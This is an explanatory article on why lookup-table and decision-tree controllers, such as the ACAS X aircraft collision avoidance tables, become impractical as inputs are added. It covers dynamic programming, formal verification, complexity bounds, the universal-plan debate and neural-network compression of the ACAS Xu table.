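# Input dimensionality as the limit of lookup-table and tree controllers

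## Controllers stored as tables and trees

A controller, or policy, is any rule that maps an input to an action; thermostats, autopilots and automatic emergency brakes all contain one. Its input dimensionality is the number of separate quantities it reads. Engineers can write some controllers out in full as a lookup table or a decision tree, which an inspector can then check entry by entry. This is valuable where a wrong action can kill people, as in aviation. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, uses tables over five or seven variables to choose actions. The approach requires a short input, so it does not suit a controller that reads camera images, which contain many thousands of numbers each.

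The state is the small set of quantities that the right action depends on. An observation is the sensor's output, from which the state must be inferred. For a car approaching another, the state might be the distance between them and how fast it is shrinking, while the observation might be a video frame or a radar echo.

### One braking rule, written twice

Suppose that a car's brakes take one second to act and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second, while the car ahead keeps a steady speed. If the gap is closing at v metres per second, it shrinks by v + v²/10 metres before the two speeds match. That is 7.5 metres at a closing speed of 5, 20 metres at 10 and 37.5 metres at 15. A sensible controller brakes when the gap is about to fall below that distance.

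Distance and closing speed vary continuously, so no finite table can list every pair of values. Discretisation divides the range of each input into a finite number of bands. Four bands of distance and three of closing speed give 12 cells, and a lookup table stores one action for each. Because that action must serve the whole cell, a careful designer chooses it for the worst case, which is the shortest distance and highest closing speed in the cell.

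| Distance | Closing at under 5 m/s | Closing at 5 to 10 m/s | Closing at 10 to 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | brake | brake | brake |
| 10 to 25 m | hold | brake | brake |
| 25 to 50 m | hold | hold | brake |
| 50 m or more | hold | hold | hold |

The coarse bands cause false alarms. A car 24 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second needs less than 10 metres to brake, but this table makes it brake anyway, because the same cell also covers a car 10 metres behind and closing at almost 10 metres per second. Narrower bands would remove most of these false alarms but would require more cells.

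A decision tree reaches an action through a sequence of threshold tests, each on a single input. This one gives the same action as the table in all 12 cells:

```
distance under 25 m?
  yes: distance under 10 m?
         yes: brake
         no:  closing speed 5 m/s or more?
                yes: brake
                no:  hold
  no:  distance 50 m or more?
         yes: hold
         no:  closing speed 10 m/s or more?
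                yes: brake
                no:  hold
```

The tree replaces the table's 12 cells with five tests and six end points, and no path has more than three tests. It is smaller because some neighbouring cells share an answer, such as those in the bottom row. A tree is not always smaller, because a rule with a more intricate pattern needs more branches and may have to repeat the same group of tests in several places.

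### How dynamic programming fills a table

A stopping-distance formula was enough to fill the braking table. Most problems have no such formula, because how good an action is depends on chance and on later actions. The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, a model with four parts: the states, the actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a cost for what happens along the way. Some accounts use rewards instead of costs, which only reverses the sign. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters.

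Dynamic programming solves such a model backwards in time. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain the procedure with a grid. The rows are an aircraft's altitudes relative to another aircraft, and the columns are the time steps left until the two meet. In the last column, the cell for equal altitude is a collision and carries a high cost, and the other cells cost nothing. Each action in the column before it then receives a score:

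score(s, a) = cost(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × best(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and best(s′) is the lowest score already found for s′. The sum runs over all possible next states.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let a collision cost 100 and any instruction to the pilot cost 1. An instruction to climb moves the aircraft up one row with probability 0.8 and up two rows with probability 0.1, and otherwise has no effect; an instruction to descend does the reverse. Without an alert, the aircraft stays in its row with probability 0.8 and drifts one row up or down with probability 0.1 each. One step before the meeting, the scores are these:

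| Own aircraft is | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| one row above | 10 | 1 | 81 |
| at the same altitude | 80 | 11 | 11 |
| one row below | 10 | 81 | 1 |

From two or more rows away, doing nothing scores zero. The calculation then uses the lowest score in each row to score the actions in the column before. Two steps out and at equal altitude, climbing scores 1 + 0.1 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.9, while doing nothing scores 9. An early alert scores lower than a late one, even though no one wrote a rule favoring early alerts. The calculation continues column by column until every state has a score for every action. These scores form the lookup table. In operation, the controller finds the cell for its current state and takes the action with the lowest score.

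The backward pass accounts for every possible trajectory without listing them one by one. The collision model that Kochenderfer and colleagues used has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, yet an ordinary 2012 desktop computer produced the table in about ten minutes.

### ACAS X and the rules it replaces

ACAS X applies this method to the final minute before a possible mid-air collision. It works alongside air traffic control and issues advisories, short instructions that should steer the aircraft clear of another aircraft, called the intruder. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ACAS X family and its path through regulation. The variant for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advisories such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The variants for unmanned aircraft, including ACAS Xu, add horizontal ones.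 *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) describes an ACAS Xu table with five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no action, and left or right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

The vertical logic reads five variables and the horizontal logic seven:

| Vertical logic | Horizontal logic |
|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the intruder | Range (distance to the intruder) |
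| Own vertical rate | Bearing of the intruder from own heading |
| Intruder's vertical rate | Intruder's heading relative to own heading |
| Time to loss of horizontal separation | Own speed |
| Previous advisory | Intruder's speed |
| | Time to loss of vertical separation |
| | Previous advisory |

Both lists are deliberately short because, as Katz and colleagues explain, dynamic programming stays tractable only while the state has few dimensions. An encounter in three dimensions involves more than five quantities, but the vertical logic cannot change the horizontal ones, so its designers combined them into a single number, the time until the aircraft come too close horizontally. The horizontal logic treats the vertical quantities in the same way. The previous advisory is on both lists because the cost model penalises reversing or strengthening an instruction, and a controller with no record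 of its last instruction could not avoid doing either.

Regulators still require the predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), on large aircraft. Its logic is a set of hand-written rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it may issue an alert. To choose an advisory, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation. Many further rules handle sensor noise, reversals and several intruders at once.

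In simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and their pilots complied. Its weakness is that it assumes one fixed future. Over Überlingen in 2002, the crew of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory, and TCAS did not reverse the advisory it had given the other aircraft. TCAS is also hard to fix, because changing one rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. The designers of ACAS X instead express their goals as costs and their expectations as probabilities, and optimisation determines the rest. In 2012 simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, an early version of ACAS X had a lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts.

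### What an inspector can do with a finite list

A table has a finite number of entries, so a computer can check whether a claim holds for all of them. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, did this for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu, which consists of five tables, one for each previous advisory. They wrote each property as a condition on the state and the advisory that should follow, then searched for states that met the condition but received a different advisory. If the search finds none, the property is proved; otherwise, it returns specific encounters that an engineer can look up. For example, one property requires the advisory "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder follows from directly behind, and the search found no exception in any of the five tables. Each table has about 90 million states, so to make the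 search practical, they first re-encoded the tables exactly in a more compact form. Any table can be checked exhaustively in principle, but doing so takes little computation only when the test for each entry is simple or the table has a structure that the check can exploit.

A second attraction is that every decision takes the same number of steps, because the discretised state gives the entry's position in memory directly. The time each lookup takes still varies. Boniol and colleagues ran ten million random lookups on a desktop computer. The average was 123 microseconds, but the slowest took about 8 milliseconds, presumably because so large a table does not fit in the processor's fastest memory. Both times are short for a system that decides once per second, but an aircraft computer would still need its own worst-case measurement.

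Updates are also simpler for manufacturers. A TCAS manufacturer has to translate a long specification into code, whereas an ACAS X manufacturer implements the lookup once and then loads a new table for each update. The labour shifts to tuning and validation. Katz and colleagues report a 15-month cycle of tuning and simulation for ACAS X, with an expensive new round of validation each time the logic changed.

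### What enumeration does not prove

An exhaustive check can show whether a table satisfies a stated property, but not whether the model used to generate the table is realistic. Kochenderfer and colleagues give an example from a simplified version of the logic, in which the model assumes that pilots need exactly five seconds to respond. The resulting table issues no alert in the last five seconds before a collision, because in the model an alert would come too late to help. If the model allows for faster responses, the alert region extends closer to the collision. Each table is optimal for its own model, but in some situations shortly before a collision, one issues an alert and the other does not.

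The full system had a similar gap. Its designers had not modelled approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly near each other on purpose. On these approaches, the 2012 version issued 38% more advisories than TCAS. Simulated encounters revealed this problem, which checking the table entries against the original model could not have revealed. A later nine-month evaluation in ordinary airline operations led to further changes to ACAS Xa's traffic alerts and tracking software.

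A failed check may also mean that the property is wrong. Boniol and colleagues tested the original ACAS Xu tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for neural-network approximations of them, and four of the properties failed in at least one table. Enumeration can find such failures, but a person has to decide whether the table gives bad advice in those encounters or the property specifies the wrong behavior.

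Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, tried to connect the vertical table to the motion of real aircraft. They derived a general formula for the safe region of each advisory because they judged the table too large for a separate proof at each grid point. The safe region is the set of intruder positions from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near miss (less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically). They proved the formula correct with a theorem prover and compared it with the table's advisories at the grid points. Parts of the table passed, but others produced counterexamples, which they reported to the development team. Some of these were advisories that a later correction could make safe, and Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System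 for Safe Advisories*, extended the proof to cover such sequences of advisories.

This result is much stronger than a check of entries alone, but it depends on strong assumptions: the aircraft knows the geometry of the encounter perfectly, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the pilot complies within a set delay. The comparison also leaves out the extra costs that ACAS X adds during flight, such as those that suppress descents near the ground.

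If the controller uses the nearest table entry, as Julian and colleagues describe for ACAS Xu, checking every entry covers every input. The vertical logic instead blends the scores of the surrounding entries, so it can choose an action that none of them recommends. Suppose that lower scores are better, and that climb, level off and descend score 0, 1 and 10 at one grid point and 10, 1 and 0 at its neighbour. Halfway between them, the averages are 5, 1 and 5, so the controller levels off.

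All of this assumes that the state is known, which is a fair first approximation for ACAS X. The system gets the range from the delay of a transponder's reply and the altitude from the reply itself, and where the tracker remains unsure, it weighs the scores over several candidate states. The state is harder to establish for road vehicles. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gives a one-line braking rule for an automated taxi: if the car in front is braking, start to brake. The rule is as easy to inspect as any table entry, but some earlier process has to determine from video whether the car in front is braking. On older cars, whose tail lights and brake lights are easy to confuse, a single frame may not be enough. What happens when the input to a table or a tree is an image, a laser scan or a sentence?

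## How table size grows with each added input

A lookup table needs a cell for every combination of input values, so each new input multiplies the number of cells. Suppose that every input takes k values. One input gives k cells, a second splits each of them into k, and after d inputs the table has

k × k × … × k = k^d cells.

When the inputs take different numbers of values, the cell count is the product of those numbers. The braking table, with four bands of distance and three of closing speed, had 4 × 3 = 12 cells. Five bands for road slope would raise that to 60, and four grades of wetness would then raise it to 240.

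Halving the width of every band doubles k, which multiplies the table's size by 2^d. That is a factor of 4 for the two inputs of the braking table and 128 for seven inputs. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this exponential growth with the number of inputs the curse of dimensionality.

Looking up an action still takes little computation as inputs are added if the controller reads only the nearest entry. A controller that blends the surrounding entries, as the vertical logic of ACAS X does, must read the grid points on both sides of the current value of each continuous input, which makes 2^d points for d continuous inputs. The vertical logic has four continuous inputs and so reads 16 points, while a controller with twenty would read over a million.

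### The ACAS Xu table and its next input

The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu shows how few inputs it takes for table size to become a practical problem. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a version whose seven inputs form a grid of 120 million states. The table stores five scores for each state, one per advisory, for a total of 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Dynamic programming originally produced a table 180 times as large, which filled hundreds of gigabytes. The designers reduced it by removing grid points in regions where the scores varied smoothly.

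If all seven inputs took the same number of values, each would take about 14, because 14⁷ is roughly 105 million. The previous advisory takes only five, so the other six average 17. This grid is coarse, since 17 bearings spaced evenly around a circle would be 21 degrees apart. Other grids for the same logic are finer, such as the five tables that Boniol and colleagues checked, which hold about 90 million states each, or 450 million together.

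The developers wanted the logic to run on existing avionics because certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues considered anything below 120 megabytes small enough for those systems. The reduced table, at 2.4 gigabytes, was still 20 times too large, although a modern computer could easily hold it.

Many quantities could be added as an eighth input, such as wind speed or the intruder's rate of turn. The figures below assume that each new input has 14 values, unless stated otherwise, and that the computer checks a billion states per second.

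| Inputs | States | Storage | Time to check every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven of ACAS Xu | 120 million | 2.4 GB | 0.12 seconds |
| One more, with only two values | 240 million | 4.8 GB | 0.24 seconds |
| One more | 1.7 billion | 34 GB | 1.7 seconds |
| Five more | 65 trillion | 1.3 million GB | 18 hours |
| Ten more | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 690 billion GB | 1,100 years |

A computer on the ground can handle one more input, but the one on the aircraft cannot. With ten more, neither the table nor the exhaustive check is feasible. Faster hardware would not change this for long, because each added input requires a computer 14 times as fast with 14 times the memory.

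### A lower bound for dynamic programming

These figures are for a regular grid. Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (1989) that, for a broad class of problems, no deterministic algorithm can avoid exponential growth as inputs are added, even by placing its points better.

Chow and Tsitsiklis studied problems in which the state consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the action of m such numbers. The process runs forever, but a discount factor β, below 1, makes each later step count for less. The costs and transition probabilities must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that their values change by at most a fixed constant times the change in their inputs. The algorithm can get information about them only through queries, which return the cost of any chosen action in any chosen state, or the probability density of any chosen transition. It must then compute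 the lowest achievable cost from every state to within an error ε. Chow and Tsitsiklis counted how many queries this takes in the worst case.

The proof imagines an adversary who alters the problem at points the algorithm has not queried. Each transition consists of a current state, an action and a next state, which together form a point in a space of 2d + m dimensions. Dividing this space into cubes with sides of length δ gives 1/δ^(2d+m) cubes. If the algorithm queries no more than a quarter of them, at least half of the grid's current states have some action for which most of the cubes remain unqueried. The adversary makes low-cost next states slightly more likely in some of these cubes and high-cost ones slightly less likely in others. Each change is small enough to satisfy the smoothness condition, but together they lower the expected cost of the next step by an amount proportional to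 δ. The algorithm receives the same answers for the original and altered problems, so it must give the same output. If the true costs of the two problems differ by more than 2ε, that output is wrong by more than ε for at least one of them.

To prevent this, the algorithm has to examine cubes about as small as the error it may make. Rust (1996), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, restates the resulting bound. Up to constant factors, the work grows as

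1 / ((1 − β)² ε)^(2d + m).

The exponent matches the work a grid method does. For a given β, the grid needs on the order of (1/ε)^d states, and each backward step considers every pair of current and next states under every action. If the actions form a short fixed list, as in ACAS X, m drops out of the exponent, and halving the error multiplies the work by 4^d, which is 16 for two state variables, 1,024 for five and 16,384 for seven.

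This is a worst-case result for algorithms that rely only on the problem's smoothness. Additional structure can greatly reduce the work. For example, when the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic, algebraic methods solve the problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the dimension. The constant factors in the bound may also depend on the dimension, so the bound describes how the work grows as the error shrinks, not how many operations a particular seven-variable problem needs.

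A controller needs only the best action in each state, which an algorithm might find without knowing the costs accurately. The 1989 paper claimed that the same bounds hold for finding a near-optimal policy. In *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) withdrew the short argument for this claim as insufficient, although they still thought the claim was most likely true.

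### Random sampling and its hidden condition

Rust showed that a randomized algorithm can avoid exponential growth with dimension when the state is continuous and the set of actions is finite, as in the ACAS X problem. The idea comes from Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an average from randomly drawn points. Its error shrinks as 1/√N for N points in any dimension, whereas a deterministic rule has to cover the space with points.

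Rust's algorithm draws N states at random and performs the backward calculation on those alone. To score an action in some state, it averages the best scores of the N sampled states, weighted by the probability density of moving to each. The same formula works for states outside the sample, so the algorithm never has to interpolate between grid points, a task that is itself subject to the curse even for random algorithms. The work grows at most as

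d⁴ / ((1 − β)⁸ ε⁴).

Doubling the number of state variables multiplies this by 16. Halving the error also multiplies it by 16, regardless of the number of variables. If the actions are also continuous, randomness does not help in general, because finding the best action is then itself a hard optimisation problem.

This success has a drawback for a designer who wants a table to inspect, because there is no longer a finite list of cells with one action in each. The algorithm instead produces N stored values and a formula, and the controller computes each action from an average over all N.

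A more serious problem is that Rust's polynomial result treats K, the Lipschitz constant of the transition density, as fixed while the number of state variables, d, grows. Rust bounds the error of one backward step by a quantity proportional to d × K / √N, where N is the number of samples. Suppose that each state variable will lie within a known tenth of its range at the next step. The next state then lies in a box that occupies 1/10^d of the whole space. A probability density must integrate to 1, so it averages 10^d inside the box and falls to zero outside. K is therefore at least about 10^d, and the number of samples the bound requires grows as 100^d.

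Robert Bray made this objection in general form in a 2022 comment on Rust's paper. If the Lipschitz constant stays fixed as variables are added, all but a vanishing share of the variables must behave almost like independent draws from a uniform distribution. Aircraft motion doesn't fit this description, because an aircraft's position one second from now is close to its position now. Rust's theorem is correct, but it is unlikely to help with a collision avoidance table that has many inputs.

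### Grids in reachability analysis

The same growth occurs in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that doesn't use probabilities. It finds the states from which a vehicle can avoid a forbidden region no matter what an opponent or disturbance does within stated limits. The standard approach solves a partial differential equation backwards in time on a grid. With 100 points per axis and four bytes per point, one copy of the solution takes 400 megabytes in four dimensions, 40 gigabytes in five and 4 terabytes in six. Engineers have therefore generally treated five or six dimensions as the practical limit.

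Newer methods handle more dimensions by avoiding a single full grid. Some split the vehicle's dynamics into smaller systems, solve each on its own grid and combine the results, which works when the smaller systems share few variables. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2020, trains a neural network to satisfy the equation at sampled states. They applied it to a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles. The trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so its answer needs a separate check before it can serve as a safety guarantee.

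### Ways to slow the growth

Table size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a few more inputs can cancel a fixed reduction. The ACAS Xu table was reduced 180-fold, but two additional inputs of 14 values each would enlarge it 196-fold. Removing inputs altogether saves more, but each removal requires an assumption about the problem.

The simplest way to reduce the number of inputs is to describe only relative positions. Describing two aircraft in a horizontal plane takes eight numbers if each has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, but only five if the inputs are range, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds. At 14 values per input, dropping three inputs shrinks the table by a factor of 2,744. This assumes that an encounter works the same way everywhere and in every compass direction, which is false near terrain or restricted airspace. Using relative altitude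 in the vertical logic relies on a similar assumption, and the extra penalties near the ground correct for it.

Mirror symmetry saves much less, only half the table however many inputs it has, because an intruder on the left calls for the mirror image of the response to one on the right. Julian and colleagues report that a compression algorithm based on the table's symmetries could not shrink the table enough without harming performance.

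Replacing several variables with a single time to conflict shrinks the table far more. At 14 values per input, the table becomes 38,416 times smaller in the vertical logic, where one number replaces five, and 196 times smaller in the horizontal logic, where one replaces three. Katz and colleagues link this to a framework called the partially controlled Markov decision process, in which the controller's actions affect some variables but not others. A climb has little effect on the horizontal geometry, so for an airliner that receives only vertical advisories, it is reasonable to assume that the advisories don't change the time to conflict. The unmanned variants can issue a turn and a climb together, and the turn then changes the time that the vertical logic is built to treat as outside its control. Combining the variables also discards detail, because two encounters can have the same time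 to conflict even if a slight turn by the intruder would resolve one and hardly affect the other.

Adding intruders would enlarge the table fastest. A second intruder brings the five extra inputs in the table above, which are its range, bearing, heading, speed and time to conflict. ACAS X avoids this by looking up each intruder separately in the same table and then fusing the scores, so two intruders need only two lookups. For each possible advisory, the system takes the worst score across the intruders, then chooses the advisory whose worst score is best. Katz and colleagues give the example of two intruders at equal distances to the left and right. A turn either way is equally bad, so the system advises no turn. If the intruder on the left is further away, the system advises a left turn.

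This method's weakness is that each score assumes all later actions will suit that one intruder. For example, flying straight for now may be safe with respect to the first intruder because the aircraft can still turn left later, and safe with respect to the second because it can still turn right. Both scores for flying straight are then good, and so is the fused score. But the aircraft cannot later turn both ways, and a table over both intruders would have shown that it needs to act immediately.

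Sparse grids keep every input but leave out most of the grid points. A full grid with 15 interior points on each of seven axes has about 171 million points. A standard sparse grid of the same resolution has 799, because it allows fine spacing on one axis only where the spacing on the others is coarse. The result is accurate if the function is smooth and does not change too sharply when several inputs vary at once. The scores of a collision avoidance system fit this condition poorly, because they change abruptly at the edge of the collision region and have kinks wherever one advisory overtakes another as the best.

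Tensor decompositions represent a table as a sum of products of one-input functions. If a score over seven inputs, each with 14 values, were a single such product, 7 × 14 = 98 numbers would replace 105 million. A sum of r products needs 98r numbers, which is still far fewer when r is small. The r required can depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a table over the altitudes of two aircraft marks the cells where the altitudes are equal. The marked cells form a diagonal, and with k values per axis an exact representation needs k products, which take more numbers than the table itself. In terms of relative altitude, the same rule needs only one marked value. Sparse grids and tensor decompositions also make inspection harder, because each stored number affects the scores of many states.

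### Ginsberg's counting argument

If a table is too large, it might be possible to store the same controller in another form. Artificial intelligence researchers argued about this in the late 1980s, when several of them proposed that a robot should prepare its reactions in advance instead of planning while it acts. Marcel Schoppers called such a set of reactions a universal plan. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg defined it as any function from possible situations to actions, which makes it a controller in the sense used here. He then asked how large a circuit must be to compute one.

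Suppose the robot has n sensors, each reading 0 or 1. Ginsberg assumed that the sensors are independent, so that every combination of readings can occur, and that together they are enough to determine the right action. There are then 2^n situations. Even if the plan only has to answer yes or no in each, there are 2^(2^n) possible plans, which is 16 for two sensors, 256 for three and over four billion for five.

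Circuits are far less numerous. A gate with two inputs and one output can be of 16 types, and each input comes either from one of the n sensors or from one of the g gates. Counting the choices for a circuit with g gates and one output gives at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits. Each circuit computes one plan, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have one. Setting the two numbers equal shows that g has to grow exponentially with n. With 20 sensors a typical plan needs about 31,000 gates, and with 40 sensors about 15 billion.

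Approximating the actions does not help much. A robot that may move 1.5 inches instead of 1.6 still has to decide whether to move at all, and the count above is for a single yes-or-no decision. Ginsberg points out that the argument applies equally to decision trees, and it also extends to neural networks. A B-bit representation can describe at most 2^B controllers, so covering all 2^(2^n) plans takes 2^n bits, which is the size of the table. A more compact format can therefore shrink some controllers but not most.

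The argument depends on the sensors being simple. Ginsberg noted that a sensor could in principle report something like "You should take action 1 now", which would make the circuit behind it trivial. He observed that Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling's robot design allowed this, because its perception component could process the raw readings in any way before the action component used them. He also gave the example of Nils Nilsson's plan for stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, but Nilsson assumed sensors that directly reported how much of the word was already in place and which block to move next, which left most of the difficulty to the sensors.

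### Structure in real tasks

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument concerns arbitrary functions and applies to any computation with many inputs. It would therefore also show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, yet people and animals can see. Vision is feasible because most combinations of pixels never occur, and tests that take little computation can sort the rest into useful categories. Chapman expected the link between perception and action to have the same kind of structure. He also cites a result by John Tsotsos that vision without memory or constraints on its input needs exponentially large circuits, while a small amount of memory reduces this to linear growth in the number of pixels.

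Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of labelled blocks, to show that the fruitcake task was not inherently hard. He ran it on 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and its decision circuit had 152 gates. The circuit moves a few markers around the scene. It places one on the bottom block of the stack to be copied, finds another block with the same label, removes whatever lies on top of that second block and puts the block in place, then moves up to the next one. At each moment it receives only a few facts, such as the label under a marker or whether a marker has reached the table, and it doesn't need the arrangement of the other blocks as input.

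Blockhead refutes the idea that a controller must distinguish every possible situation. It is much weaker evidence about perception, because Chapman's visual system read the positions and labels of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of processing pixels. The circuit could be small because another component had already reduced the scene to a few relevant facts, which is close to the workaround Ginsberg had described.

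*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as stored results that save time but use more memory, and argues that the extra memory is often worth it. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) disputes the assumption that sensors are independent. It considers a world of N blocks, which has roughly N^N states, but the size of its plans grows only as N³. For nine blocks, that means 387 million states but a plan size of 729, ignoring constant factors. The plans are smaller because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if something is on top of the block you need, move it away" covers every pair of blocks, whereas a table would need separate entries for each.

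Ginsberg accepted approximate plans for particular tasks, such as locomotion or a video game, and thought it practical to prepare for all reasonably likely events. He objected that Schoppers took the necessary structure for granted.

A later theorem in Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* supports that complaint. They considered planning problems in which every action has at most two preconditions and never undoes what an earlier action achieved. For these problems, they sought a universal plan that always reaches the goal when it is reachable, and whose size and time per answer grow only polynomially with the problem's description. They showed that a family of such plans would also solve the hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which would have consequences that complexity theorists widely believe to be false. The task becomes easy if either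 the size limit or the time limit is dropped. An exponentially large decision tree can answer quickly, and a small program can work out a new plan at every step if it has unlimited time.

Simple rules of motion therefore do not guarantee that a small controller will work, so designers have to check each task for structure that would allow one. For ACAS Xu, they could try to reproduce the table's advisories with a smaller controller that uses the same seven inputs.

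## A table, a tree and a network on the same seven inputs

In 2016, Julian and colleagues tried to shrink the 2.4-gigabyte table to below 120 megabytes, using a folded table and a neural network. They added decision trees in 2018 and compared each smaller version with the original table state by state.

Scores take up most of the table. A list of only the best advisory for each state would need three bits per state, or 45 megabytes in total, and would contain no errors. But ACAS Xu also needs the scores to handle an uncertain state or several intruders. A useful copy of the table therefore has to reproduce the scores accurately enough that the best advisory rarely changes.

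### Three ways to copy the table

The folding method splits the scores into 25 smaller tables, one for each pair of previous and next advisory. For each horizontal geometry, it finds the lowest score across all values of the time to loss of vertical separation, stores that minimum separately and subtracts it. The remainders are nearly the same in many of the 25 tables, or are mirror images of each other, so a group of tables can share one stored remainder. A tolerance sets how similar the tables in a group must be. The strictest setting left 15 groups, and the loosest left one.

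The decision trees work like the braking tree, except that each end point stores the average of the five scores over its region. The training algorithm picks the threshold that leaves the least variation in the scores on either side, then repeats this within each part until the tree reaches a set depth.

The neural network passes the seven inputs through six layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer gives the five scores. Only the network's 600,000 parameters need to be stored.

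| Copy | Size | States where the best advisory differs from the table's |
|---|---|---|
| Folded table, strictest tolerance | 813 MB | 0.3% |
| Folded table, middle tolerance | 447 MB | 6% |
| Folded table, loosest tolerance | 173 MB | 12% |
| Decision trees | up to 100 MB | over 6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2% |

At its strictest setting, folding preserves almost every advisory, but even its loosest setting misses the memory target. Trees can meet the target, but they give three times as many wrong advisories as a network one-fortieth their size. Only the largest trees in the study, all above 100 megabytes, matched the network's accuracy.

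A likely reason is that each test in a tree uses only one input. Whether two aircraft will collide depends on distance, direction and speed together, so the edge of an alert region is usually slanted relative to the input axes. A tree has to approximate a slanted edge with many small steps, whereas a network unit computes a weighted sum of inputs and can represent such an edge directly.

### A loss that protects the best advisory

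Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The usual loss, squared error, suits this task poorly. Suppose the table scores a right turn −10.0 and a left turn −10.2, where higher is better. A network that outputs −10.15 for the right turn and −10.05 for the left is off by only 0.15 on each, but it ranks the left turn higher. A network that outputs −9.0 and −11.2 is off by 1.0 on each but ranks the turns correctly.

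Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalises an error more heavily if it could change the choice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version as a formula. If e is the network's score minus the table's score, the loss for a system with five advisories is

- e² if the best advisory scores too high or another advisory too low;
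- c(e² + |e|) if another advisory scores too high;
- 4c(e² + |e|) if the best advisory scores too low.

They set c to 40. The factor of 4 compensates for the fact that each state has four other advisories but only one best.

The network in the earlier studies kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories when trained with the ordinary squared error, but 90–94% with the asymmetric loss. The trees were trained without a comparable loss, since their algorithm used only the variation in scores, so the comparison of wrong advisories favours the network somewhat. However, the network also reproduced the scores themselves more accurately, with a typical error of 0.9 against more than 3 for trees of up to 100 megabytes.

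The asymmetric loss does little to keep the other advisories in order, and the top two changed in 24% of states, compared with 7% under the strictest folding. This could matter with several intruders, when the best compromise may be an advisory that is second best for each of them. The loss also exaggerates the gap between the best advisory and the rest. ACAS Xu adds extra costs to its scores in flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early, and these often failed to change the network's choice as they would have changed the table's. The researchers corrected this by including the extra costs when they determined which advisory to treat as best in training.

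### Results in simulated encounters

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the network had 1.27 near misses per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.55. The network also issued slightly fewer alerts. It can outperform the table it copies because the table uses the nearest grid point, while the network's output varies smoothly between grid points. In one encounter, the network therefore issued a turn command earlier than the table did, in time to avoid the intruder. According to the 2016 study, the reduction in alerts may not carry over to ordinary traffic because the simulated encounters concentrate on near misses.

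The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce its scores. This was too slow for older hardware, since the system may have to handle 30 intruders, each with several candidate states, within one second. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the task among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical times and five previous advisories. Only one network runs for any given state, which made this design slightly faster than the table.

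The first array was less safe than the table. One cause was a penalty in the table for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass close to each other. It applies only inside a sharply bounded band of states, and a small network cannot reproduce such a jump without errors elsewhere. The researchers took the penalty out of the training data and had the system calculate it separately in flight. They then added the correction for the extra costs. A new set of 10 million encounters, with an updated table, gave these results:

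| Controller | Near misses per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 67% | 2.7% |
| First array of networks | 1.85 | 57% | 4.8% |
| Penalty calculated separately | 1.56 | 61% | 4.4% |
| Extra costs included in training | 1.45 | 65% | 3.1% |

On average, the final array performed about as well as the table. It had about 1% fewer near misses, a difference that may be due to chance, and 16% more reversals.

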